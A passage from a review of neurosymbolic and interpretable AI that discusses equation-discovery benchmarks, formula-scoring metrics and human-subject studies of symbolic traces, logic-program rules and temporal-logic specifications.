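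Researchers built 120 new datasets with realistic ranges of values, and another 120 that also contain irrelevant variables. Friction, for example, depends on the friction coefficient and the force pressing the surfaces together, but someone who didn't know the law might also record the contact area and the speed. The software has to identify which variables to leave out of the equation, as a scientist would.

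### Resemblance to the right answer

Matsubara and colleagues also object to the usual ways of scoring formulas. A complicated formula can have a low error without resembling the law, and a simple one isn't necessarily closer to the truth. Counting exact matches gives a formula with one wrong term a score of zero, the same as a formula with nothing right.

They propose an edit distance instead. It treats both formulas as trees and counts the node insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one into the other. They normalise the count to make formulas of different sizes comparable. In a user study, this distance correlated significantly more strongly with people's judgements than an existing measure did.

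That is useful evidence about the measure, but it doesn't show that anyone understood the equations. Researchers can calculate the distance only when they know the true formula, and a formula can be a small distance from the true one and still be badly wrong. The voltage across a capacitor is V = q/C, where q is the charge and C the capacitance. Changing the division to a multiplication is a single edit, but in the new formula a larger capacitance raises the voltage instead of lowering it. To test understanding, researchers could ask people what happens when the capacitance doubles, or when they would expect the formula to fail.

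### Problems a language model hasn't memorised

For systems that use language models, researchers also have to rule out the possibility that the model recalled the equation instead of discovering it. *LLM-SR* found that its system often solved the Feynman problems in a single pass, which suggests that the language model had already memorized the equations. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote 239 problems in two groups for *LLM-SRBench*.

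The 111 problems in LSR-Transform turn known laws around. Where a textbook gives the gravitational force between two masses, for example, such a problem could ask for the distance:

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{G m_1 m_2}{F}}$$

This is the same law in a form that probably appears much less often in the language model's training data. The other 128 problems, LSR-Synth, combine familiar terms with invented ones. A formula for the rate of a chemical reaction might add the invented term kA²/(1 + βA⁴) to the standard term −kA², where A is a concentration. GPT-4o checked that the problems were new, and two specialists checked that they were plausible.

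Shojaee and colleagues removed transformed problems that a language model could solve without data, to keep models from answering from memory. GPT-4o mini still found the right form of the equation for 7.2% of those that remained, using only the description. On the invented problems, it found the right form for none in chemistry, biology or materials science, and for a few in physics.

GPT-4o scores an answer by comparing its form with that of the true equation, ignoring the constants. It agreed with human evaluators on 94.6% of 130 sampled problems. But *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026), which used GPT-5 as the judge, reports that a common mistake by the judge was altering the constants in the true equation.

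When the benchmark launched, the best system found the right form for 31.5% of the transformed problems. On the invented problems, the best system found it for about 14%, averaged over all four sciences. The 28.1% that Shojaee and colleagues give as the best result on the invented problems comes from only the 25 problems in materials science.

On the materials problems too, equations could fit the data well without having the right form. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, LLM-SR's equations were accurate to within 10% on 22 of the 25 problems, but only one had the right form. Shojaee and colleagues found that systems that recovered more of the true forms also tended to predict more accurately outside the range of the training data.

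### Recovering the exact formula

Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026), in *ERBench*, give an example of why accuracy within the training range is misleading. They fitted a polynomial to the temperature of a cooling object over the first 35 minutes. The polynomial matched those data closely but predicted that the object would later become colder than the room. The formula that PySR found for the same data stayed much closer to the true curve.

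Testing outside the training range would rule out the polynomial, but it can't distinguish every pair of formulas. At x = 1,000, x² is a million and log x is about 7, so x² and x² + log x would be indistinguishable in slightly noisy data. The logarithm might still be the scientifically important part. Kahlmeyer and colleagues therefore score whether a system recovers the true formula, allowing for a constant factor or offset. Constants inside the formula must be correct, so this test is stricter than LLM-SRBench's test of form.

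The benchmark has 10,000 public formulas for development and 1,000 secret ones for testing. Users receive data from the secret formulas, with the problems and variables reordered each time, and submit their software's answers. They see only their average scores, which makes it harder to tune a system to the test.

PySR recovered 29% of the secret formulas, and gplearn, another program that evolves formulas, recovered 5%. Three other systems recovered almost none. All the systems ran with their default settings, and none was built on a large language model. On the Feynman problems, PySR recovered nearly every formula with up to three operations and almost none with more than 13.

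Kahlmeyer and colleagues also give partial credit with the Jaccard index, the number of distinct sub-expressions two formulas share, divided by the number that occur in either. The formulas (x + y)·z and (x + y) + z share x, y, z and x + y, four out of six, for a score of 0.67. PySR averaged 0.49, from which they conclude that PySR's wrong formulas share half their parts with the true ones. But that average includes the 29% of formulas that PySR got right. If those scored 1, the wrong ones averaged only about 0.28, barely above the 0.25 of a plain weighted sum of the inputs.

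### What the latest scores measure

Reported scores on LLM-SRBench are much higher for newer systems, but most of these scores measure how well a formula fits the data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Harness-Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery*, train a small language model to use a library of numerical tools that a larger model wrote. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A-SR*, give one language model several roles, such as proposing formulas and simplifying them. The table compares their results with scores for finding the right formula.

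| Source | System | Problems | What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | trained model with tools | LSR-Synth | error of at most 1% at every test point | 79.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues | A-SR with Llama 3.1 8B | LSR-Synth | error of at most 1%, ignoring the worst 5% of points | 48.3% |
| Shojaee and colleagues | LLM-SR with GPT-4o mini | LSR-Transform | right form | 31.5% |
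| Shojaee and colleagues | LLM-SR with GPT-4o mini | LSR-Synth | right form | about 14% |
| Kahlmeyer and colleagues | PySR | ERBench | right formula, apart from a constant factor or offset | 29% |

Li and colleagues' system still fits 71.3% of the problems when the permitted error is only 0.1%. That is impressive, and with so little error allowed, many of the formulas may well be correct, but the score doesn't measure how many are. A-SR's score is weaker evidence because it averages results on training and validation data.

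Recent results for recovering an equation's correct form are much lower. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* reports single-digit percentages for all the methods it compared on LLM-SRBench. In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents run their own experiments on the data between attempts. Their system recovered more true equations than PySR, LLM-SR or the same agents without experiments, but they tested it on only 12 problems.

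Some of the failures come from badly fitted constants. Wang and colleagues added their improved fitting method to existing systems and tested them on LSR-Synth, which they count as 129 problems. PySR went from about five correct forms to 15, and LLM-SR went from ten to 16. The researchers had also refitted the original systems' final formulas, so the gain came from guiding the search better rather than from a final adjustment.

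One test compared fitting methods on 200 candidate formulas that had improved a search. A standard fitting routine with one starting point did substantially worse than the best available fit on 70% of them. Giving the routine several starting points reduced this to 54.5%, and the new method to 9.5%. Even with better fitting, no system found the right form for more than about one problem in eight.

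### Choosing when nobody knows the answer

A scientist with new data has no true formula to compare with and may have several candidates that fit about equally well. Li and colleagues choose among theirs with the Bayesian information criterion, which adds a penalty for size to a measure of error:

$$n \log(\text{mean squared error}) + k \log n$$

Here n is the number of data points, k is the size of the formula, and the formula with the lowest total is chosen. Suppose a formula of size 5 has an error of 0.010 and one of size 9 has an error of 0.009. With 100 data points, the totals are −437.5 and −429.6, so the shorter formula is chosen. With 1,000 points and the same errors, they are −4,571 and −4,648, so the longer one is chosen. The criterion gives a consistent way to decide whether the data justify an extra term, but it compares only the formulas on the list. Kahlmeyer and colleagues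 used it to choose their polynomial for the cooling object, and that polynomial still predicted an impossible temperature.

If the candidate formulas disagree somewhere, the scientist can take a measurement there. A thousand more measurements of a pendulum between −0.5 and 0.5 radians might not distinguish sin x from x − x³/6, but one at 3 radians, with the pendulum almost upside down, would. Listing several formulas is therefore more useful than reporting only the top-ranked one, because the scientist can compare them to decide where to measure next.

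Sometimes the measurement that would show which formula holds is impossible, because an astronomer, for example, can't make a denser clump of dark matter. A derivation from theory, like those AI-Hilbert produces, can help in such cases, but the theory of Kepler's time would not have supported his laws. Kahlmeyer and colleagues describe a 2025 system, AI-Newton, that starts without a theory and forms its own concepts, such as mass and energy, from quantities that stay constant across experiments. If such a system formed a concept new to physicists, they would have to work out what it meant before a derivation from it could explain anything to them.

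When a scientist can't use measurements or theory to choose between the remaining formulas, they can still use what the formulas have in common. Both sin x and x − x³/6 have a slope of 1 at x = 0 and rise more slowly on either side of it. An engineer whose spring's displacement stays between −0.5 and 0.5 can rely on these shared properties without knowing which formula is right.

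## What people can do with symbolic explanations

An engineer who checks a formula's units and slopes uses knowledge that most people lack. To find out what other readers gain from symbolic explanations, researchers have asked people to rate how clear an explanation is, predict what a system will do, perform a task after reading the explanation, or notice when something is wrong. People who do well on one of these tests don't necessarily do well on another. Few of the experiments used a complete neurosymbolic system, but they tested the kinds of symbols such systems display, including named steps, logic programs and lists of rules.

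### Clear steps and predictable failures

*Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people understand the modules in a neural network. At each step, the network runs all its modules, such as "find" and "compare", and takes a weighted average of their results. It can learn how to weight them without example programs, and after training, one module gets over 98% of the weight on average. The trace shows that module, the words of the question it used and the part of the image it picked out. Using only the top module at each step lowered accuracy on CLEVR from 93.0% to 90.0%, so the displayed sequence is close to the real computation but leaves a little out.

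They compared this network with MAC, which also works in steps and focuses on particular words and image regions, but its steps have no names. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rated the clarity of 200 traces from each model on a scale from 1 to 4. In another test, workers saw 100 traces from right answers and 100 from wrong ones, without the final answer, and predicted whether the model had succeeded, a task where guessing would score 50%.

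| Model | Clarity (1–4) | Correct predictions of success or failure | Accuracy on CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module network, trained with example programs | 3.47 | 54.5% | 96.5% |
| Module network, trained without them | 3.33 | 62.5% | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% | 98.9% |

People found the version trained on example programs the clearest, but they predicted its failures least accurately, and not reliably better than chance. Hu and colleagues suspect that the example programs taught it to show sensible steps that don't reflect how it solves the problem. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, its traces would then be plausible but unfaithful.

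The experiment is better evidence about clarity than about prediction. People did better than guessing on the version trained without example programs, but with 200 examples per model, its six-point lead over MAC could easily be luck. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 1,000 examples per model. Each MAC trace had 12 steps, more than the module network used on average, so people may have rated MAC's traces less clear simply because they were longer. The experiment also had no group that saw only the picture and the question, and people might have predicted some of the failures without a trace because some questions are obviously harder than others.

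### Teaching people a rule

In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie distinguished three levels of learning program. A weak learner improves its predictions with more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches people what it has learned, so that they do better than people who study only the data. A neurosymbolic system that prints readable rules may be a strong learner, but only a test on people can show that it is ultra-strong. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends ultra-strong learning as a central objective for AI systems that do science.

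Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) ran the first such test in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. They began by studying what makes a logic program easy to follow, using 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in Prolog, a logic programming language. One of the four programs defined two relations, p1 and p. X is p1 of Y if X is the father or the mother of Y, so p1 means "parent". X is p of Y if X is p1 of somebody who is p1 of Y, so p means "grandparent". Some students saw a version in which "father" and "mother" also had meaningless names.

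The students answered seven questions about each program and suggested a name for p. Those who named it correctly scored higher on all four programs. The gap was largest for "ancestor", where students who gave the right name averaged 5.8 correct answers and those who gave a wrong name averaged 3.1. Naming a relation may help people reason about it, but stronger students would probably do better at both.

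Muggleton and colleagues found little evidence that making a program shorter helped people. The definition of "great-grandparent" takes eight rules without the helper p1 and three with it. Students who saw meaningless names and answered the questions before naming the program did better with the shorter version, but even that difference wasn't significant at the usual level (p = 0.09).

The researchers then disguised the grandparent problem as fictional chemistry, so people couldn't rely on what they knew about families. Metagol, a program that learns logic rules from examples, found the rule. People couldn't work it out from the examples alone, but they could apply Metagol's rule correctly to new cases.

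This is good evidence that people can learn something from a machine's rule that they wouldn't have found alone. But the rule was short and correct, and its symbols came directly from the data. In a neurosymbolic system, a network identifies the symbols and could get them wrong. The researchers also compared the rule only with examples, not with another kind of explanation, such as a few sentences of English.

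### Rules that help and rules that harm

Even a correct rule can make people worse at a task. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, define the effect of an explanation as

$$E_{ex} = C_{ex}(D, H, M(E)) - C(D, H, E)$$

C is how accurately a group of people, H, applies a concept, D, to new cases after studying the examples, E. Cₑₓ is their accuracy after studying an explanation based on M(E), the rules a machine learned from those examples. If Cₑₓ is lower than C, the explanation did harm.

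The researchers tested people on the Island Game, which is noughts and crosses in disguise. Players claim territories and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A program called MIPlain learned a winning strategy, and the researchers translated it into English and pictures. The strategy uses the idea of a pair, which means holding two of the three territories needed for a win while the third is still free:

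- To win in one move, take the territory that completes a set of three.
- To win in two moves, choose a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
- To win in three moves, make exactly one pair, so that your opponent has to block it, and reach a position where you can win in two.

The main comparison involved 58 Mechanical Turk workers whose initial scores were close to average. All practised on sample positions and saw the right moves, and half also read explanations. Those who read explanations did better than the others on two-move positions (p = 0.028) but no better on one-move positions. On three-move positions, their scores fell after they read the explanations (p = 0.005). A standard correction for testing three kinds of position would lower the threshold for significance from 0.05 to about 0.017, and only the fall on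 three-move positions would still be significant.

Ai and colleagues propose two limits to explain these results. A strategy that is too complex does harm because people learn only part of it. A strategy also gives no benefit if applying it takes as much mental effort as solving the problem without it, which would account for the one-move result. The researchers estimate from the workers' descriptions of their own play that the workers could take in about two clauses of MIPlain's program, while the three-move strategy has seven. This estimate comes from the same experiment as the scores, so it still needs confirmation with new participants.

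The workers' descriptions also suggest that people can play better without being able to state the rule. Among those who had read explanations, only two of 37 descriptions of two-move strategies met the researchers' standard for high quality, compared with one of 33 among those who hadn't.

The results may not hold for other people and games. Three earlier experiments with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, which the researchers attribute partly to adults already knowing the game. They also tested university students on the Island Game, but the main analysis included only nine, two of whom had received no explanations.

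MIPlain's strategy was easy to put into words partly because the researchers had given the program the concept of a pair. An earlier program, MIGO, learned to win without that concept. Its rule for winning in two moves is to choose a move after which the opponent can't win immediately and can't stop you from winning on your next turn. This rule is equally correct, but a player has to work through every possible reply to apply it.

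Teaching a complex strategy in stages might avoid some of the harm. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) found tasks where people understood a concept better if they had learned another one first, and where explanations of the earlier concept helped with the later one. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that explanations written by a language model are not yet enough to teach people an active learning strategy, which is a way of choosing informative examples.

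### Checking what a rule allows

Before a company lets a robot follow a set of rules, someone has to check that the rules prevent every kind of behaviour the company wants to avoid. Engineers can write such rules in signal temporal logic, which describes what must be true at which times. Suppose a robot has to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a guard. An engineer might write

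$$F_{[0,30]}(\text{at goal}) \;\wedge\; G_{[5,30]}(\text{distance to guard} > 1)$$

F means "at some time in this interval" and G means "at all times in this interval". The formula allows the robot to run into the guard at step 3, even though it looks reasonable. To notice this, a reader has to imagine a route that obeys the formula and still fails.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to judge specifications for a simple game of capture the flag. Thirteen of the participants were familiar with formal methods, the use of logic to specify and check systems. Each person decided whether each of 30 specifications guaranteed a win, allowed a loss or was impossible to satisfy. They were right 45% of the time on average. Answering "guarantees a win" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications in the pool did guarantee a win.

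People were usually right about specifications that guaranteed a win but usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop looking once they find one winning plan. This would be dangerous in a safety check, where the aim is to find a plan that fails.

Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three. Participants familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The researchers also reviewed 25 papers that claimed specifications in temporal logic were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people.

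In a follow-up from the same laboratory, also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people more thorough. They recruited 55 people and had some of them draw routes that obeyed the specification before judging it. These participants had to draw three winning routes to call a specification safe, or one losing route to call it unsafe. One group also received feedback on whether their routes obeyed the specification.

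| Group | Correct judgements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the specification only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes and got feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing routes nearly doubled the time people spent, but the differences in accuracy weren't significant. With about 15 people per group, the experiment could have missed a gain of ten points or more. The scores can't be compared with the earlier 45% because people now chose between two answers instead of three and the researchers excluded eight participants who had given up.

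In the group without feedback, 34% of people's routes broke the specification they were supposed to obey, which showed where some people went wrong. One participant took a better approach and imagined that the robot was trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could do something similar by generating borderline routes for people to examine. This would take advantage of the symbolic specification, because a computer can search for routes that satisfy it.

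The participants in both studies had one short session with an unfamiliar game, and professional safety engineers would probably do better. The participants also had to consider everything a specification allowed, which is much harder than reading the trace of a single answer. The results are therefore more relevant to someone approving a system's rules in advance than to someone investigating one mistake.

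### Length, new concepts and transparency

Developers often treat a short list of rules as interpretable. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports experiments on how different kinds of complexity affect people reading decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules in which a reader looks for the one that applies. Nearly every increase in complexity made people slower. Adding lines or defining new concepts slowed them much more than repeating the same variables.

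For example, one line might define a new concept, "bad weather", as rain or snow, and later lines can then use it. Readers need some time to take in the new concept, but it can save lines elsewhere, as p1 did in the great-grandparent program. Counting rules measures the lines saved but not the extra time. A developer who shortens a rule set by inventing concepts should therefore check that readers get faster.

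Speed is only one measure of how well people use rules. A related paper, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), also measures accuracy and satisfaction. An accident investigator who takes ten seconds longer and gets the right answer may be no worse off, but the delay would matter to someone who has to approve hundreds of decisions a day.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which Stan and colleagues cite, reports experiments with 3,800 participants. The participants saw models that made the same predictions but differed in how many inputs they used and whether people could see how they worked. People who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. Transparency also made people worse at noticing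 and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues assigned people to the models at random and registered their plans in advance, so their evidence is stronger than that of most of the smaller studies. They didn't test symbolic traces, and a trace that points to a wrong step might make mistakes easier to notice. But a developer can't assume this from a test in which people predicted the system's normal output.

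### Comparisons that are missing

None of these experiments compared a symbolic trace with a written rationale or a heat map for the same answers. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a medical study, comes closest, but it tested only written and visual explanations of an AI system's advice, not a symbolic trace. People took 36 seconds per case without an explanation and 43 seconds with both kinds. They spent no more time on cases where the explanation was wrong, which suggests that a wrong explanation didn't make them look more closely.

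This gap matters because a language model can write a fluent rationale for almost any answer. If people catch fewer errors with a rationale than with a program's trace, that would be a strong argument for keeping the program. If they catch as many, a developer has less reason to accept the loss of accuracy that Wan and colleagues measured for VisProg with a newer vision model.

Each of the three areas also lacks more basic tests:

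- **Images.** Hu and colleagues' participants predicted failures, but they didn't have to find the faulty step or correct it. Gupta and Kembhavi's test of reworded instructions had no comparison group without traces.
- **Knowledge graphs.** Huang and colleagues' small study of drug predictions can't show whether explanations helped people reject the wrong ones, and Nunes and colleagues measured which explanations people preferred.
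- **Equations.** Matsubara and colleagues' participants judged how similar formulas were, but they didn't have to use one to predict the result of a new experiment.

The experiments also left out reasoning shortcuts, such as a driving system that reports pedestrians as red lights and still stops correctly. To test whether people notice this one, researchers could show one group the system's traces with the images, a second group a written rationale with the images, and a third group only the images and the car's actions. They could then ask each group what the car would do if it were an ambulance allowed to cross red lights. People who had noticed the shortcut would predict that it might drive on with a pedestrian in the road.
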